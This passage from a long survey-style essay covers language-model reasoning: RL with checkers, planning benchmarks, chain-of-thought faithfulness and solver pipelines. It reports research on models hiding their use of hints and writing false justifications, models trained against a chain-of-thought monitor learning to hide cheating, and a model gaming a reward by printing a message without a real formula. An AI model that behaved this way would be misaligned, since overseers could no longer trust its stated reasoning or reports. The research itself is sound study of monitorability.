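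In principle, then, a language model could run the algorithm of a planner or of Cyc's inference engine in its chain of thought. The theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and some of them assume idealised attention. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of the theory covers what transformers can express rather than what they can learn. The proofs also assume that every written step is correct, but real models make errors like those that ruined long Tower of Hanoi solutions.

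### Training against a checker

Developers get models to use long chains of thought productively through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 with a version that works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer.
2. It writes several attempts, each with its own chain of thought.
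3. The program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group, using the formula A = (r − mean)/standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative A less likely.
6. The cycle repeats with new problems.

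If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an A of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Any habit that helped the successful attempts, such as going back to check a result, becomes more common, though nobody showed the model how to check. If all eight attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the choice of problems matters a great deal. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves, for a simplified case, that rewarding only final answers can teach a transformer to reason, given the right training data.

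By the definition used here, such a model doesn't go beyond learning, because nothing with stated rules checks its output once it is in use. But an explicit component may have been essential in making it. These components do very different amounts of reasoning. Comparing a number with an answer key takes hardly any, running a program against tests takes more, and checking a formal proof takes a complete set of logical rules. Lake and Baroni's network also owed its skill partly to explicit rules, because a program with a grammar generated its training examples.

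The success of reasoning models is good evidence that users can sometimes have a strong reasoner without a symbolic tool running alongside it. It is poor evidence that AI developers can do without such tools, because training relied on a program to check the models' answers. That program judged only the results, so a chain of thought with two mistakes that cancelled out earned the full reward. The method can provide much less feedback in areas such as legal advice, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

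### Plans by models and by planners

Planning is a good test of whether learned models can reason on their own, because a program can check every step of a plan. Researchers usually state the problems in PDDL, a formal language for describing the available actions, what each requires and what it changes. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and nothing may be on top of the block.

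Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on small problems of this kind, and it produced valid plans for about 12% of them on average. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems (34%), none of which had more than five blocks. It solved 14% of the package-delivery problems. When the researchers gave the Blocksworld actions misleading names, its score fell to 4%, and to 2% with random names. Changing the names doesn't affect a planning program, and it shouldn't much affect a system that reasons from the stated rules. Valmeekam and colleagues reasonably concluded that GPT-4 was relying mainly on familiar patterns.

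That conclusion no longer holds for the best models. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used far harder problems, with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. The prompt contained the PDDL files, a short checklist of common mistakes, and example plans from two other domains. Each model had one attempt per task. A separate program, VAL, then simulated every plan and discarded any that contained an illegal action or missed the goal.

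In the 2026 version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was replaced by a random string. Renaming had eliminated nearly all of GPT-4's Blocksworld score in 2023, but it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about 6%.

The total conceals large differences between domains. The 2025 version compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a strong classical planner, and the two were practically level.

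| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make sandwiches for children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern with several robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors by lift | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: collect samples and send data with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
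| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: gather spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA overall because it solved 50 more in Childsnack and Spanner and 49 fewer in the other six domains combined. In Spanner, the simple strategy of picking up every spanner on the way to the gate works for any number of spanners. A model that has found this strategy can write out the plan directly, while a planner has to search for it. Search did much better in Rovers and Sokoban, where early choices interfere with later ones in less predictable ways. A different selection of domains could easily have given either system a clear lead.

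The models may also have recognised the domains. All eight are familiar to planning researchers, and the prompt for the ordinary tasks gave the domain's name. New tasks prevent a model from reproducing a memorised plan, but it can still use a published strategy for Blocksworld. Random names remove the label without changing the structure, so a model might still work out that it is stacking blocks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random names than with ordinary ones in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld. This suggests either that it recognised those domains anyway or that results from single attempts are noisy. A stricter test would need domains that nobody had written about.

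Even so, some of the valid plans had more than 500 steps. If errors were independent, a model would need about 99.86% accuracy at each step to complete a 500-step plan half the time. This is strong evidence that learned models can do at least some planning.

The planner's great advantage is its low running cost. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and at most 30 minutes per task, while DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of memory on specialised chips. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100 in fees. A company that already has its problem in PDDL would be foolish to use a language model where a planner works, and Corrêa and colleagues don't suggest doing so.

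Weaker models are still sensitive to the names used in a problem. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the relations in Blocksworld, such as "on" and "clear", while keeping the problems otherwise identical. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never declined to answer, so each failure was an invalid plan presented as a solution.

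### Finding a plan and ruling one out

A model may also be good at one part of planning and bad at another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models from three families on 1,040 planning questions of eight types. They then asked which statistical model best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. The winner assumed two separate abilities and multiplied the chances of success on each:

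P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the chances multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on one part and a 10% chance on the other answers correctly only 9.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities, operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers whether an action is allowed now and what it would change. Larger models and longer chains of thought improved it. Structural enumeration covers what could ever happen from a given starting point and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. This ability barely changed. On the hardest type of question, about which actions are reachable, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.9%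 with a chain of thought.

On questions about which facts are reachable, the model's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 70.0% when the researchers gave it a complete and correct list of the reachable states. Accuracy fell to 35.4% when the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, mostly because the program misrepresented the problem or enumerated the states wrongly. Across all question types, whenever the program's list was right, the final answer was right too. The model therefore benefited from explicit search but could not reliably set it up itself.

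Huang and colleagues tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters, and they accept that larger ones may differ. Their result is compatible with Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, because finding a plan requires only one path to the goal. Showing that no plan exists requires ruling out every path, and their models were bad at that kind of survey.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) found the same weakness using 50 tasks, ten of which were impossible. The four models tested recognised an impossible task in under 10% of attempts. They included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is far from the frontier, so the strongest systems may do much better. Given enough time, a planner with a complete search method can establish that a task is impossible by exhausting the possibilities.

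The same study compared writing a whole plan in advance with acting one step at a time. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when planning in advance but only 40% when acting step by step. Acting step by step should never be harder, since an agent could write the whole plan first and then carry it out. But the agents seldom checked the current state before changing it, and a single illegal action ended the attempt, a rule the researchers chose because such an action might be dangerous in real use.

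### From school problems to FrontierMath

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school-level mathematics word problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, which suggested that they had partly memorised the originals. Some of the problems included an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the five. On these problems, accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

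*GSM-Symbolic* is widely cited for the view that language models only imitate reasoning. It was good evidence about the models of 2024, though even then the strongest ones lost little accuracy when only names and numbers changed. The planning results suggest that frontier models have since become much less sensitive to surface details.

The difficulty of the problems that models can solve has changed even more. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

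Any sensible definition of reasoning includes a system that can do this. The result is weaker evidence that a bare network can do it, because Epoch has usually let models run Python code on these problems, and the code can take over long calculations in which a model might slip. But the learned model still had to find the idea that made a calculation worth running. Automatic grading of final answers also doesn't show whether the argument behind each one was valid, a question that computer-checked proofs can address.

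### Most cases and every case

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the planning tasks, but that average could describe two very different systems. It might solve 68% of the tasks every time and the rest never, or it might have a 68% chance of solving each one. One attempt per task can't distinguish between these cases. In the first, users could learn which tasks not to give it. In the second, it could fail any task, even one it had solved before.

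If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, at least one of three attempts will succeed 97.3% of the time, but all three will succeed only 34.3% of the time. The higher figure matters to someone who can recognise a correct answer, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. For someone who has to act on each answer without checking it, the model is wrong 30% of the time. Benchmarks that count the best of several attempts don't measure how reliable the model is for that user.

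Even the best classical planner left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But when a sound planner runs out of time or memory, it returns no plan, so its failure is obvious. A language model can return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to tell valid plans from invalid ones, and they note that adding it made the combined method sound even though the models are not.

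VAL did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro produce its 245 correct plans. Without VAL, a user would have received the same 245 plans mixed with any invalid ones the model produced for the other 115 tasks, with no labels showing which were valid.

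## Whether a model's stated reasoning explains its answer

A user with no program to check a model's plan may still be able to read the model's chain of thought. Whether a careful reader could find a bad step there depends on the chain of thought's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer.

An inference engine's trace is faithful because it records the program's own operations. Cyc applies the rules in its trace to conclude that a parent is smiling, so deleting the rule that people love their children makes that derivation fail. A language model's chain of thought, by contrast, is generated text. It can affect the answer because the model takes its earlier tokens as input for later ones. But the input also includes the question, so the network may work out the answer directly from the question, regardless of the written steps.

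Researchers often overlook this difference. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### Editing the reasoning

One way to test faithfulness is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of the whole population with at least four. It wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and chose 7.2%.

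The researchers then replaced 24% with 20% in the model's reasoning but left the question alone. The model continued from the false step and arrived at 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. If the model's answer hadn't depended on its written steps, it would have stayed the same.

In another test, they cut the chain short at different points and asked the model for an answer each time. The last column below gives the average share of answers that changed.

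| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model depended on its written steps for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without them. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. Larger models' stated reasoning was often less faithful than that of smaller models, perhaps because the larger models needed the steps less.

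Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the model wasn't storing information in its choice of words. These tests can show that the reasoning affects the answer, but reasoning may still be accurate when it has no effect, just as someone who knows the answer to a sum by heart can write out the correct working.

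### Hints that go unmentioned

The other common test adds a hint. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

In a 2023 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint, arranging the options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this refutes the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. It doesn't show that the written reasoning has no effect.

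In 2025, Anthropic gave reasoning models hints and checked whether they mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the shortcut. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote several steps of working, including invented arithmetic, that ended in 4.

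These percentages depend heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no training in long reasoning. The choice of grader matters too. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic grader rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another rated 82.6%.

What people learn also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the final answers would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

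Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for competition mathematics problems on which a model made a plainly illogical leap without acknowledging it. People confirmed such leaps on 13 of 69 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode, 5 of 114 in its reasoning mode and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1. When Claude in its ordinary mode graded its own work in a separate session, it found an illogical step in all 13 cases, but it also objected to 40 of the other 56 solutions. This is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the strongest models are aware of such errors.

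### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought omitting a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything that happens in a network with billions of parameters. On three small models, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful under the hint test. But when they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint.

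They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. Let x be the question without the hint and x_h the question with it. Let c be the reasoning the model writes for x, and c_h the reasoning it writes for x_h, which doesn't mention the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

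The indirect effect is the change in p from swapping the reasoning while leaving the hint out of the question. If p rises from 5% to 35%, the new reasoning must have caused the rise, because nothing else changed. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on every task. So the reasoning helped determine the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on.

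This is a good reply to the claim that chains of thought don't affect a model's answer, but it doesn't help the reader much. A model might argue for C because a professor recommended it, and that argument might then cause the model to answer C. The reader still wouldn't learn why the argument favoured C.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main result has a similar weakness. With 16 attempts per question, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. A model that mentioned him in only 13% of independent attempts would have about the same chance, and most users read one attempt. More attempts hardly helped the small models when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting.

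### Steps that a model has to write down

A model may have to show its reasoning on hard problems, because it can't solve them without writing out the steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The answer to one problem was 4,056, and the clue gave it as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

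Some clues were too complex for the models to work out without a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model may have left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. A separate model that saw the reasoning but not the clue detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a chain of thought that attributes the numbers to a dream and then works out 23 would pass METR's standard, because it shows the calculation. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. The prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

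The result applies only to reasoning that a model can't do without writing, and newer models can do more without it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved only those that would take about six minutes at most, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

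Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training were also better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes to the network's design improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make a model better at controlling the content of its chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but the trend weakens METR's argument, because a clue that forced a 2025 model to write out its working may not force a 2026 model to do so.

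A transformer still has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps should still require the model to write out intermediate steps. But this doesn't guarantee that people will be able to understand what it writes. Training can also make the written reasoning misleading. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models rewarded for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

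### Other evidence about the causes

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, can sometimes test a model's stated explanation. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, not as a chain of thought, but it shows how a correct answer can come with a false account of how the model produced it.

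*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines this approach with editing. It corrupts one reasoning step, removes the later ones, and examines how the answer and the network's internal states change. Such methods can test whether a particular step mattered, but they don't yet provide anything like Cyc's trace for a whole answer. Barez and colleagues also note that current tools often need a lot of computation and can be hard even for experts to interpret.

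People misreport their reasons too. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and then justify the diagnosis from a textbook. Barez and colleagues draw a similar comparison with human rationalisation. The comparison is a fair objection to holding models to a standard that no person meets, but it is not a reason to believe a model's stated reasons. People trust the doctor because she has a good record and a colleague can check her reasons against the symptoms.

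### What a logical trace leaves out

A faithful trace can also mislead, because it shows how a conclusion follows from the premises but not whether the premises are true. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each piece has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A complete trace would show how the program used the wrong number, but a judge would have to know the right number to notice the error.

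A trace also begins only after someone has translated the question into formal language. If a language model does the translation, as GPT-3 did badly for Cyc, that step has no trace. Long traces are another problem, because few people will check a hundred-step argument carefully. Even so, readers of a trace know which premises to check, but they can't be sure that a chain of thought includes everything that affected the answer.

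### Accuracy or explanation

Lenat and Marcus made explanation a requirement for trustworthy AI. Rudin proposes a stricter rule for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, which is that nobody should use a black box unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and several colleagues say they expect this rule would rarely allow a black box.

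She mainly objects to adding a second model to explain the first. If the second model matched the first completely, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which ones. It may also match the first model's answers while relying on different factors. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an explanation could cite race when the original model never used it. A chain of thought comes from the same model as the answer, but it can also mislead by citing plausible factors that had no effect on the answer.

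Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate. Three learned rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data. However, her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. Nobody has a similarly short set of rules that can summarise a patient's notes. Her argument is a strong reason not to use a language model to predict arrests, but a much weaker reason not to use one for tasks that have no interpretable alternative.

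The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a careful test of whether something works can be a better guide than a convincing explanation. The Swedish mammography trial is an example of such a test. London and Rudin disagree less than it seems, because he is concerned with cases where requiring an explanation reduces accuracy, and she thinks such cases are rare.

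The pneumonia project is a difficult case for London's view because the most accurate models had probably learned the dangerous pattern about asthma. Researchers found the pattern in a readable rule before anyone was harmed, whereas a trial that followed the models' advice might have revealed it only after patients had died.

Some researchers argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still check the diagnosis by comparing that justification with the patient's symptoms and test results. Barez and colleagues object that such explanations may lead to too much trust and hide systematic bias. Both points are right, but they concern different uses. The doctor needs a good argument for one diagnosis, while a hospital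 that wants to know whether the model treats patients differently because of their race needs to know what caused its answers. The hospital would learn more by changing the race in otherwise identical records than by reading the model's reasons.

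## Translating a problem into logic for a solver

An inference engine gives a faithful trace, but only for questions that someone has translated into its formal language. Language models can now do much of that translation. In the standard pipeline, a model writes a formal version of a problem stated in ordinary language, a solver or another exact program computes the answer, and the model or a short script turns the result back into words. The model no longer has to carry out a long deduction without error, and most of the remaining risk lies in formalisation, the translation into the formal language.

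### What the model writes and what runs it

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) describes several early systems of this kind. In PAL (program-aided language models), by Gao and colleagues, the model writes a Python program and a Python interpreter runs it. Three systems from 2023 had the model write logic instead. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used four engines for different types of problem. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used one theorem prover, but translated each problem ten times and took a majority vote on the answer. SatLM, by Ye and colleagues, used Z3, a Microsoft solver.

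| System and type of problem | What the model writes | What computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| PAL: arithmetic | A Python program | A Python interpreter |
| Logic-LM: simple deduction | Facts, if-then rules and a query | Pyke, which chains rules together |
| Logic-LM: statements with "every" and "some" | First-order logic | Prover9, a theorem prover |
| Logic-LM: ordering puzzles | Variables, their possible values and constraints | python-constraint, a constraint solver |
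| Logic-LM: law school admission puzzles | Constraints | Z3 |
| LINC: deduction | First-order logic | Prover9 |
| SatLM: logic and arithmetic | Constraints | Z3 |

A program for an arithmetic problem sets out the steps of the calculation, so the model has to supply the method. A list of constraints only describes what a solution must look like, and the solver searches for one. He and Wang found that GPT-4o tended to write step-by-step programs even for logic puzzles, and often skipped steps. When they gave it one worked example, in which each sentence of the puzzle appeared as a comment with its constraint underneath, its score on one set of puzzles rose from 38.1% to 71.7%.

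Logic-LM can also repair some bad translations. If the engine rejects a formula, the model receives the error message and tries again. This catches formulas that break the rules of the formal language, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message.

### A puzzle with three houses

He and Wang's worked example is a small zebra puzzle, in which clues determine who lives where. Arnold, Eric and Peter live in three houses, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. One eats grilled cheese for lunch, one pizza and one spaghetti. Their favourite colours are red, white and yellow. Each name, lunch and colour becomes a variable whose value is a house number, and each clue becomes a constraint.

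| Clue | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 1. The people who like red and yellow are neighbours. | \|red − yellow\| = 1 |
| 2. The spaghetti eater likes yellow. | spaghetti = yellow |
| 3. The pizza eater lives next to the person who likes red. | \|pizza − red\| = 1 |
| 4. Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater. | Peter = spaghetti − 1 |
| 5. The spaghetti eater is Eric. | spaghetti = Eric |

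Three further constraints require the names to have different house numbers, and likewise the lunches and the colours. That leaves 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements. A constraint solver tries a value for one variable, removes the values that this rules out for the others, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Here the reasoning is short:

1. Pizza and spaghetti are in different houses, and spaghetti goes with yellow. So red has two different neighbours, pizza and yellow, and must be in house 2.
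2. Yellow and spaghetti are therefore in house 1 or 3. House 1 would put Peter in house 0, so they are in house 3.
3. Eric lives in house 3, Peter in house 2 and Arnold in house 1.
4. Arnold eats pizza and likes white, and Peter eats grilled cheese and likes red.

Suppose the model misreads clue 4 by taking "left" from the point of view of residents looking out at the street, who see the houses in the opposite order. It would then write Peter = spaghetti + 1. The spaghetti eater can't be in house 3, because Peter would be in house 4. The solver puts Eric in house 1, Peter in house 2 and Arnold in house 3, the mirror image of the correct answer. Every step is valid, exactly one arrangement satisfies the constraints, and the output contains no sign of a mistake.

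Some mistranslations are easier to notice. If the model translated clue 5 as spaghetti = Peter, the translation would contradict clue 4, and the solver would report that no solution exists. If the model translated "directly to the left" as "somewhere to the left", Arnold and Peter could swap houses and two arrangements would fit. Listing every solution would reveal the ambiguity, but He and Wang's example retrieves only one, so it could print the wrong one without warning.

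### Premises that go missing

Olausson and colleagues examined translation errors closely. On ProofWriter, which contains computer-generated problems with short, regular sentences, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with LINC, about 26 percentage points more than with a chain of thought. The gain came from the prover, because when the model wrote the formulas and then judged the conclusion itself, it did no better than when it answered directly. On FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in more natural English, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with a chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

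Ordinary English leaves out a lot that a prover needs. In one problem, people who read books gain knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. The model's formulas omitted the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't derive that he gained any knowledge. In another, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single label, so the prover couldn't derive that the man was German. GPT-4 also made syntax errors in about 13% of its translations.

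These omissions usually led LINC to answer "uncertain". When it answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the chain of thought. But it correctly identified only 60% of the statements that were true or false, compared with 75% for the chain of thought. Classical logic explains this pattern, since removing a premise can never make a new conclusion follow. A reversed clue can still lead to a wrong answer, because it adds a false premise. In an engine like s(CASP), even a missing fact can lead to a wrong answer.

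The two methods also mostly failed on different problems. At least one was wrong on 74 problems, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those were themselves ambiguous or flawed. Running both methods and checking the problems where they disagreed would therefore have exposed most of the errors.

### Much search, little unstated knowledge

He and Wang compared GPT-4o's chain of thought with solver pipelines on several kinds of problem. The table gives the best result they reported with a solver.

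| Problems | Chain of thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, all sizes | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| Zebra puzzles, hard | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| School arithmetic with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| School arithmetic with an input to recover from the answer | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Deduction from everyday science facts | 81.8% | 27.4% |

He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem requires a lot of search and little implicit reasoning. A zebra puzzle with six houses and six features has 720⁶, or about 10¹⁷, possible arrangements, but its clues state everything the solver needs. With a solver, even the small model CodeLlama-13B scored 35.2% on zebra puzzles, more than GPT-4o scored without one. The science problems need only a few steps, but they depend on knowledge the text doesn't state, and their sentences have clauses that are hard to separate.

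The result for science facts probably exaggerates the contrast. He and Wang tested these facts only with Prolog, a logic programming language, and without a worked example. The same set-up scored 28.9% on zebra puzzles, compared with 58.8% when the prompt included an example.

The models were also old when the study appeared in December 2025. CodeLlama dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model trained to try possibilities and backtrack. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since matched a classical planner on problems that require extensive search, so the solver's advantage in accuracy has probably shrunk for the best models. Better models may also make fewer translation errors, which would help the pipelines. The study still usefully explains what makes a problem suitable for a solver, but its percentages don't indicate how well current systems perform.

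### Training a model to use a solver

Most of these pipelines use a model that learned about solvers only incidentally, from code in its training text. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained models specifically to translate problems into solver programs. They began with 1,260 examples, each pairing a problem in English with a correct solver program. One problem is to count the ways to pack exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and six. The formal version is 4x + 6y = 50, where x and y are non-negative integers, and the solver finds four solutions.

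Reinforcement learning followed, on 1,575 puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The creators of these puzzles had generated a logical formula first and then used a language model to put each part into English, so the correct formula was known. For each attempt, the model received the sum of four rewards:

- 0.1 for giving its answer in the required format.
- 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer.
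- 0.1 for a program that ran and used the solver assigned to that attempt.
- 1 for a formula logically equivalent to the correct one.

The penalty makes guessing at random on these yes-or-no questions worse than abstaining. To test equivalence, Z3 searches for a case that satisfies one formula but not the other. In the three-house puzzle, the correct arrangement satisfies the original constraints but not the version with clue 4 reversed, so the reversed version would score zero for equivalence.

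After training, Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, scored 97.2% on 525 new puzzles of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable general model, scored 93.0%. Qwen scored only 14.1% before training, mostly because it failed to use the answer format. A fairer baseline is the same model trained to use tools in general, without the reward for equivalent formulas or the introductory solver examples. That version scored 83.5%.

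Sun and Meel also removed the equivalence reward and kept the rest of the training. Accuracy fell only to 91.2%, but the share of correct formulas fell from 94.0% to 80.6%, so at least one answer in ten was right without a correct formula. Some programs now only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the reward for a working program. Final accuracy, the usual measure of these pipelines, can therefore stay high even when many translations are wrong.

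The skill transferred only partly to other puzzles. On 1,901 problems from a different collection, which included Sudoku and sliding-tile puzzles, the trained model scored 59.9%, up from 33.9%. Special training made this small model excellent at one kind of translation, but Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger general model, still did better across many kinds, scoring 72.5% on the same problems.

### Sending questions directly to exact engines

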